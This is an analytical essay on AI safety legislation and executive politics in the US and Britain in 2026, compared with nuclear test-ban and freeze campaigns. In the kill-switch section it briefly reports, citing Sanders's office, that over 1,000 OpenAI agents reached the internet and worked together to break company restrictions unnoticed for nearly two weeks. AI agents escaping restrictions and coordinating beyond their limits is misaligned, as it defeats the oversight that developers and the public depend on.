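A treaty or a law protects a gain after the ally leaves office, but it does not help with the other problems. Signing a treaty can make demobilisation worse by leading supporters to think the work is finished.

Movements have more control over what an ally concedes if they say early which concessions they would oppose. SANE would have found this difficult in 1963 because its co-chairman, Norman Cousins, was promoting Kennedy's treaty. An open fight over underground tests might also have reduced Senate support for the treaty. SANE could still have supported ratification and begun a campaign against underground testing the next day.

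Similar losses have happened outside the nuclear field. In earlier work, Heaney and Fabio Rojas found that the American antiwar movement of the 2000s yielded to the Democratic Party before the party had acted decisively on the movement's main demands.

### Did movements without allies achieve less?

Allies disappoint, but much of the evidence suggests that movements without them achieve even less. Every American limit in the table needed somebody in office to propose it, and Giugni found that protest by itself had almost no effect. If the movement had refused to work with Kennedy in 1963, there would probably have been no treaty, and fallout from American and Soviet tests would have continued.

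The comparison is less clear, though, because strong movements attract allies. Senator Kennedy took up the freeze after voters in Massachusetts kept asking him about it. A movement without allies is therefore often also weak, and it may fail more because it is small than because it lacks allies.

Some movements have also won gains from leaders who did not share their aims. The Townsend Plan made gains in states that Democrats did not control. Jacques Chirac endorsed a complete test ban during the 1995 boycott. Bush signed the 1992 moratorium against his wishes, although in that case the movement had allies in Congress.

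The reply is therefore right that a movement usually needs someone in power to write the law or sign the treaty, but that is no reason for the movement to leave the pressure to that person. Carter sincerely wanted a test ban, but he had almost no campaign behind him and left office without a treaty. The freeze campaign had mass support but no president on its side, and its central demand never became law.

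## Legislators who have taken up AI safety

By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress from progressives to conservatives were sponsoring limits on advanced AI, but Congress had passed none of their bills by early December. The binding American safety laws for the most capable models came from California and New York, and both laws are weaker than the bills their sponsors first wrote.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

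On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors released the bill on 23 September. Its main provisions appear in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026):

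- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligent AI.
- Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules.
- After that, they would submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public.
- Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".
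- The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The Sanders-Casar bill is much stronger than the 1982 freeze resolution, which only set an objective for negotiators. The freeze was to be mutual, while the bill would stop American companies first and seek agreements with other countries afterwards. Casar acknowledged objections to this and answered that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address what Chinese companies would do during an American pause.

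Another difficulty is that the bill defines superintelligence broadly. The term usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also includes systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would separately ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Some models already on sale probably meet one of these tests, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has said that he does not want to pause all AI and hopes it will bring medical breakthroughs, so the definition may cover more than he intends. Other critics reject the bill's aim. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called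 a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" that would slow medicine and science.

The bill had no realistic chance of passing the Republican Congress of 2026. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that its sponsors also wanted Democratic presidential candidates to take up the issue. Senator Kennedy's presidential hopes had helped the freeze in much the same way, though they probably reduced its Republican support.

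*Reason* reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, a priority for the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already proposed a similar measure, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). A ban of this kind would leave existing products alone, which removes one objection to the larger bill. But it would also be hard to define, because engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. The law would have to state how much of that work people must direct.

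Randy Kehler of the freeze campaign would have called the narrower ban a bite-sized piece. Such pieces had mixed results in Congress in 1983. Casar still supports the full ban, so its advocates have kept their sponsor.

### Bills to test models and switch them off

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a more limited bill in September 2025. It would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of human control. Developers would have to take part, and any that refused could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not set a standard that a model must pass. The department would recommend a permanent system of oversight, and Congress would decide whether to adopt it.

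A year later the two senators pressed their leaders for a vote. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they warned that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". The bill is easier for a Republican to support than a ban because it would make an existing practice mandatory.

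Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who is no relation to the Massachusetts Kennedys, wanted AI developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems. He planned to ask for unanimous consent on 16 September, which would have passed the bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objected. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he thought any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. Kill-switch bills were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

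Under Kennedy's bill, only the companies would control the switch. The competing House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The difference matters because a company may have strong commercial reasons to keep a system running. Neither kind of switch helps until somebody notices a problem. In July 2026, according to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out.

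The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that companies would not have to follow them.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

The AI safety bill with the best prospects in September 2026 was still unpublished. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz were negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. By 29 September, the talks had stalled.

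*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what aides and a lobbyist told Reuters about the draft. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In return, the federal law would override state AI laws.

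The negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Many Republicans wanted industry to lead. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, for example, suggested that companies first work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then write some of their rules into law. The negotiators had also not settled how much power the government would have to block a model.

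Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, was an older dispute. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Companies dislike following different rules in different states. Many safety advocates fear that Congress will replace the state laws with something weaker. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not in the talks but said she would oppose preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

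The same dispute affected the leading House bill, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start". For advocates, though, the publishing requirement would add little to what California already requires, and no state could try stronger rules for three years.

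Even a complete Senate agreement was unlikely to get past the House and the president. President Trump had called the danger a hoax and could veto a bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police" and did not need the government to tell them to slow down. He also rejected a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge to China. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if a country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so does a company. Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but members left for a six-week recess and he proposed a meeting with AI executives at the White House.

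The only reason Cruz gave for the standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), was that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so a committee could not vote on it until the session after the election. The argument over testing was probably the most direct cause, since it divided the negotiators. Preemption made compromise harder because any concession by Klobuchar could have lost her Cantwell's support. A veto was likely, so neither party had much reason to make a painful concession just before an election.

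### What the November election changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. From January, Johnson will no longer control what the House votes on, and Cantwell is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz. The current bills expire with this Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

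With 56 senators, Democrats would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if Hashim's highest House estimate was right, 29 Republican representatives. Hawley and Louisiana's Kennedy have both sponsored AI safety bills, so a modest bill could get 60 votes, but a veto-proof majority is much less likely.

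Hashim has predicted that Congress will pass a bill on the most advanced models early in 2027 and that Trump might sign it. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, however, Basu (2026) wrote in September that federal agreement was almost unimaginable this year and probably until early 2029, whoever won Congress. Basu underestimated how far the election might change Congress, but his main reason for doubt was Trump's opposition, which the election did not remove. The House is now likely to vote on an AI safety bill, but it is much less certain that one will become law.

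Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, reported that the election also upended Republican plans to override state laws. Companies still want a single national rule, and Democrats can now ask for more in exchange for one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

The result is weaker evidence of public support for AI limits than some sponsors suggest. Casar called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", but Hashim, who favours strong legislation, says AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Many of those measures restricted data centres, which people also oppose for their noise and their electricity and water use. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but the answer to such a general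 question is little evidence of support for a ban. Support for the nuclear freeze was also high until pollsters asked about a freeze that would preserve a Soviet lead.

Senator Edward Markey, who introduced the freeze resolution in the House in 1982, is among those who will benefit from the new majority. After the election, he joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas they would need new forests.

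### Slotkin's joint committee and the House caucus

On 6 December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced AI models, on new data centres and on sales of powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) describes this as one of the most sweeping proposals in the Senate. She also wanted a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. Slotkin (2026) called this "the first step" and said the committee should have "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry.

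The 1946 committee had nine members from each chamber and could send the same bill directly to both, which most joint committees cannot do. This would be an advantage for AI legislation, because several committees now share the subject and each can delay the others. The new committee could not pass a law or restrict any company itself, but it could make a binding bill easier to write and pass.

The atomic energy committee is also a warning, because its members came to see themselves as champions of nuclear technology. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and for decades the committee promoted the nuclear power it was supposed to supervise. Congress took away its powers in 1977, partly for that reason. The committee did help critics of nuclear testing once, when its 1957 hearings on fallout put worrying scientific evidence on the public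 record. Advocates who support Slotkin's committee therefore have good reason to care who sits on it and whether its duties include promoting the AI industry.

Other Democrats want select committees, which Congress sets up for a particular subject. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed one with subpoena power, and Lieu suggested one to House Democratic leaders. The Center for American Progress supports a joint select committee to address automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Such a committee could force companies to hand over documents, but it might not have the authority to write bills. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly in late November.

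In the House, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill-switch bill. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with no formal power over legislation, but this one could help keep Republicans involved, which the freeze campaign failed to do. However, its founders are unlikely to support a ban. Whitesides said that choosing between doing nothing and banning AI altogether is "a false choice".

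### State laws in California and New York

State legislators have produced binding rules, though they made large concessions. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after OpenAI, Meta, Google and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Newsom argued that a law based on the size and cost of models could miss dangerous smaller ones and give the public a false sense of security.

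Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener used their report to write a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

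New York followed a similar course. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law:

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers could not deploy them | No such prohibition |
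| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

New York's law kept a tighter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, 72 hours rather than 15 days, and created a new office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In both states the legislature passed a bill that could have stopped a release, but the governor insisted on transparency requirements instead. This looks like a milder form of President Kennedy's 1963 bargain over underground tests. Unlike the freeze sponsors, Wiener and Bores still won laws that companies have to obey. Incident reports could also provide evidence for stronger rules later. But these modest duties could disappear if Congress passes a weak federal law that overrides the states.

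### Money for and against the sponsors

The AI industry tried to deter legislators from sponsoring AI safety bills. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's first target was Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for an open House seat in Manhattan. By February 2026 it had spent more than $1 million on ads against him. Several of the ads attacked his earlier work for the data company Palantir and did not mention AI safety, which suggests that the group's strategists did not think the RAISE Act would lose him votes.

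Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. An affiliated committee spent about $450,000 on advertisements supporting Bores. His primary is a poor test of how much either side's spending affects a race, because the other candidates included Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson.

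Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports the journalist Casey Newton's verdict that pro-AI super PACs got almost nothing for their money across the November election. Newton said the same of Elon Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars, but Musk had many aims besides AI, so most of that money should not count as spending against AI safety sponsors. Democrats also gained seats because of high prices and the conflict with Iran, which no AI advertisement could have changed. The result therefore doesn't prove that supporting AI safety wins elections, but it does make the industry's threat less frightening to a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill.

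The freeze campaign had little power to reward friends and punish opponents. AI safety advocates now have some, but much of it depends on Anthropic, which sells advanced AI and could change its position. Representative Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, objects that AI executives help write the laws on their own industry and fund the politicians who vote on them. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. His objection is too sweeping, since California and New York passed laws that parts of the industry fought, but it also applies to money from safety-minded companies. A legislator who relies on Anthropic's support may find it harder to back a pause that Anthropic opposes.

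### How advocates work on legislators

Some groups try to win allies by briefing legislators directly. ControlAI, a London non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords and the rest in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI's staff mostly made contact through unsolicited emails, and found that few of the parliamentarians they met had heard the case for extinction risk in any detail. They asked each one to support a public statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and that Britain should introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems.

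By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary who had worked for years on reducing nuclear dangers. The campaign shows that advocates with a small staff can win public support from many legislators without mass protest. By contrast, the freeze campaign had wanted to build local support for years before going to Washington.

Parliamentarians risk little by signing, however, and the statement binds nobody. In Britain the government decides most of what the House of Commons debates, so 100 supporters who include no minister cannot make a law. The signatures are most useful as a list of people whom ControlAI can later ask to do something harder, such as vote against their own party. Many may refuse if their constituents are not asking for the same thing.

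Advocates disagree about the Sanders-Casar bill in the United States. ControlAI and the protest group PauseAI campaign for prohibitions or pauses like those in the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal to end the AI race, so he may accept limits as strong as the sponsors want if China accepts them too.

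Advocates also disagree about weaker bills. Some oppose the Obernolte-Trahan bill because it would override state laws. This disagreement could help if politicians accept a moderate bill to avoid a ban, an advantage that Bradford Martin thought the freeze campaign lacked. But it will do harm if a sponsor changes a bill to please one group and loses another's support. Advocates could reduce that risk by telling sponsors early which concessions would lose their support, especially concessions on state laws.

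### Freeze resolutions and testing laws

The freeze resolution of 1983 asked for a great deal and would have bound nobody. The 1992 law asked for less, but it stopped American nuclear tests against a president's wishes. The AI proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Would it bind companies? | Position in early December 2026 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar ban | Yes, with prison terms | No realistic path in this Congress | Freeze, in its political use |
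| Khanna's ban on self-improving AI | Yes, until safeguards exist | Not law; Casar wants a similar ban next year | Neither yet |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing | Yes, they must take part in tests | Sponsors are asking for a vote | 1992 law, but with no halt |
| Thune-Klobuchar draft | Yes, and government could block a release | Stalled, with no published text | 1992 law |
| Kennedy's kill switch | Yes, but they control the switch | Not law | Neither |
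| Slotkin's joint committee | No | Newly proposed | Neither, but could write a binding law |
| House safety caucus | No | Launching | Freeze sponsors |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No, the guidelines are voluntary | Not law | Freeze |

The Sanders-Casar bill is the hardest to classify. It is far more binding than the 1992 law, but in 2026 it has worked like the freeze resolution. It puts a large demand on the agenda and lets politicians declare their position with little risk that they will have to carry it out. If it came close to passing, some supporters would probably withdraw, as they did when the freeze campaign asked Congress to cut off money for weapons tests. The other risk is that the House passes a version with so many exceptions that members can vote for it and still promise the industry that nothing will change.

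The Thune-Klobuchar draft comes closest to the 1992 law because it would give the government a limited power to block a model's release. How close depends on details the senators had not settled. The 1992 law required the weapons laboratories to name a specific problem before they could test. An AI law would have similar force if developers had to show that a model was safe before releasing it. If officials instead had to prove that the model was dangerous, using the company's own tests, they could rarely block a release.

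Being part of a spending bill that the president wanted helped the 1992 law most, and none of these proposals is in such a bill yet. In 2027 Democrats will help decide what goes into the annual spending and defence bills, and could try to add an AI testing requirement to one of them. They would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump might veto the whole bill. The industry's supporters can also attach preemption to a bill that Democrats want.

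An AI law would also be harder to enforce. The government paid for every American nuclear test, so Congress could stop them by refusing to fund them. Private companies pay for most AI development, so a federal limit would need inspectors, access to the companies' computers and penalties that courts would uphold. The officials running the inspections would answer to the president, so a reluctant administration could weaken the law after Congress passed it.

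## Sympathetic officials in the British and American executives

The executive would have to enforce any law on AI, and ministers and officials can also do a good deal without one. In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was an ally on AI safety in 2023. In the White House in 2026, several senior officials worked on safeguards while President Donald Trump publicly dismissed the danger.

### Rishi Sunak and the Bletchley summit

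In March 2023 Sunak's government published a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and gave little space to catastrophic risks. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Six days later the three executives signed a one-sentence public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

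The timing suggests that the company heads influenced Sunak, but other people were making the same case. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay that April against the race to build "God-like AI". In June he became chair of the government's new AI taskforce. Matt Clifford, another investor, helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative. Sunak also wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, which would have given the country a leading role in a new field after it left the European Union.

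It is hard to say which of these mattered most. Street protest probably mattered very little, because the groups demanding a pause were tiny and had just formed. Experts and executives seem to have persuaded Sunak in private, much as foreign physicists reached Gorbachev through Velikhov.

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute to test models for Britain, and the American commerce secretary announced a counterpart during the summit.

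Sunak did not put any of this into law. A week before the summit he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because governments did not yet understand the technology well enough to write sensible rules for it. His institute could test a model only if the company agreed, and could not stop a release.

### What outlasted Sunak

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to the Labour Party, whose manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill the following year would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and make the institute independent of ministers. The government postponed the bill in 2025 and had not published it by the end of that year.

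Labour had a majority of more than 170 in the House of Commons, so it had enough votes to legislate. Ministers more likely delayed because they wanted AI investment, wished to stay close to the Trump administration and were caught in a dispute over whether companies could train models on copyrighted work. Labour's promise went further than anything Sunak had offered, but no minister made it a priority, and the movement outside government was too small to make the delay politically damaging.

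The institute did better. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or free speech. Three days earlier the American vice president, JD Vance, had criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, and many people saw the new name as a gesture to Washington. The change was smaller than it looked, because the institute kept working on how humans might lose control of AI and that July started a fund for research on the problem. It also kept its funding. In November 2026 the Associated Press put the American testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

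Since Sunak left, the institute has kept AI risk on the government's agenda, much as the American arms control agency did for arms control. But no law protects the institute, so a minister could close it or cut it back. Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, and gave the money to charity. He can still speak about AI risk, but with less authority than a politician with no connection to the industry.

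### The White House camps

In America the disagreement ran through the president's own staff. By September 2026 senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described one camp that wanted some oversight and another that feared it would slow development or reduce competition. The evidence for where each official stood varies a good deal:

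| Official | Role | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff until 9 November | Encouraged some oversight | Press reports, no named source |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Encouraged some oversight | Press reports, no named source |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director until November | Took part in pressing Anthropic to withdraw a model | Unnamed officials |
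| David Sacks | Former AI czar, now an outside adviser | Opposes a new AI regulator | His own speech and posts |
| Emil Michael | Senior Pentagon official | Wary of a slowdown and of new rules | Press report, no named source |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Opposes fixed legislation | His own interview |

Sacks and Kupor stated their views openly, while Wiles's and Bessent's support for oversight is known mainly from news reports. Their reticence is understandable in an administration whose president calls the danger a hoax. But it means advocates have no public commitment to hold Wiles or Bessent to, whereas Senator Hatfield's support for a nuclear freeze was on record from 1979.

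*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department and the White House science office were also competing for influence over AI policy. The Commerce Department controls export rules and the AI testing centre, while the science office, under Michael Kratsios, has no regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the report "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters that the two were one team.

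Wiles managed these rivalries. For eight months she was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, and routed the work of the departments and agencies that dealt with AI. A chief of staff largely decides which papers and people reach the president, so she could keep a proposal moving through the government without asking him to endorse it in public.

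### The export controls of June 2026

The officials who favoured oversight showed their power most clearly in June, when Anthropic released its model Fable 5. Cai and Haslett (2026) reconstructed the events from unnamed officials' accounts in a Politico report, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people could get round the model's safeguards. The administration had asked Amazon for feedback, and Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, had no obvious wish to harm the company.

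Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross and others discussed the model the next day. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily, then forced the withdrawal by imposing export controls. The controls are on the public record, but the account of who met and what they argued comes only from people inside the government, who had an interest in appearing decisive.

The ban lasted a couple of weeks and also covered a second model, Mythos 5. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, points out that the administration had to use export law because the United States had no AI safety law. In the same month Trump signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. Under it, officials could not require a company to submit its next model for review, although they could take a product off the market in an emergency.

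Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all went through the voluntary reviews, Curi's sources said. By early September the White House had also finished a framework for reviewing some of the most advanced models before release, but had not published it. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted that many details of the process were confidential. Some may need to be, since publishing a test of whether a model can assist hacking could help hackers. But the secrecy also kept outsiders from judging how strict the reviews were or noticing if officials dropped them.

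### Trump and Sacks on a slowdown

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, and several rivals agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying "We can put guardrails" before blaming "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen. On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that robots would not take over the world. He wrote online that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

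The case that he and Sacks made was better than that remark. It had three parts.

1. **China.** Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the United States was ahead. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the United States loses its lead and the world is no safer.
2. **Regulatory capture.** Sacks suspected Amodei of wanting rules that established companies could afford and newer rivals could not. Large firms in many industries have done well out of regulation, so the suspicion is reasonable.
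3. **Freedom to slow down.** If a company finds its unreleased models frightening, Sacks wrote, it can stop. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He added that companies already have a selfish reason for caution, because they could face enormous legal claims if their products made a damaging cyberattack possible.

The argument about China is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone. It is a much weaker objection to testing American models before release, which doesn't have to take long, and it doesn't rebut Amodei's proposal to negotiate with China as well.

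Trump and Sacks also disagreed about what regulation would do. Sacks thought it would protect the leading companies, while Trump said that strongly enforced regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both could be right about different laws, since a light one might burden only small rivals and a very heavy one might ruin every company. The effect depends on how Congress writes the law, so neither argument is a reason to have no law.

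Sacks is right that a single company can slow down without anyone's permission, but several companies acting together might need it, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law. Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver for this reason. Legal liability helps with harms that a court can measure and a company can pay for. It would do little about a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company, and nothing about one that destroyed the courts.

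In his interview with Curi, Kupor argued instead that a fixed set of rules would soon be out of date and have unintended effects. He thought outside audits and reports to company boards could achieve much of the same result, because directors who ignore them risk trouble under securities law. Rules for AI do age quickly, but securities law mainly protects investors, and a board could satisfy investors while leaving everyone else at risk.

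### Trump and Xi in September

Bessent played a larger part in talks with China than in anything the administration did at home. Unnamed sources told Reuters in July that he would lead the first official AI talks between the two governments under Trump, according to Quartz (2026). On the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he worked with Chinese officials on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

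Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet on the results. The two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create the incident channel. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

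In public, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this set Trump apart even from Xi. Xi's statement deserves little weight, though, because he accepted no limit on Chinese companies and Beijing did not immediately comment on the American account of the agreement.

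Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments also did not settle what counts as an incident or what they would have to tell each other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and the comparison is fair. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 limited no weapons, although the partial test ban followed within two months. But the test ban came after years of negotiation, and in September 2026 the United States and China had hardly begun to negotiate.

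The new vocabulary has made some campaigners' demand for a ban on superintelligence easier to misunderstand. They mean a future system, but American government documents now use "super intelligence", as two words, for AI as a whole, including products that millions of people use at work. Nothing suggests that Trump chose the term to cause this confusion.

### The task force and the testing centre

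Late in September Trump decided against making Bessent his AI czar, according to *Trump Nixes Bessent As AI Czar, Now the Hunt Continues* (Clark, 2026), an article on a conservative website. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton that also included Bessent and Vance, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Kupor, who became a co-chair, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helped pay for the campaign against Alex Bores.

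The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due about the beginning of February 2027 if the period started with the announcement. Kupor said its instructions were to avoid holding back innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path. He thought the force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. Sympathetic officials have a seat on the force, but its instructions make it hard to defend any proposal that slows a company down.

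The other change concerned the government's testing centre, which began as the American counterpart to Sunak's institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in 2026, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

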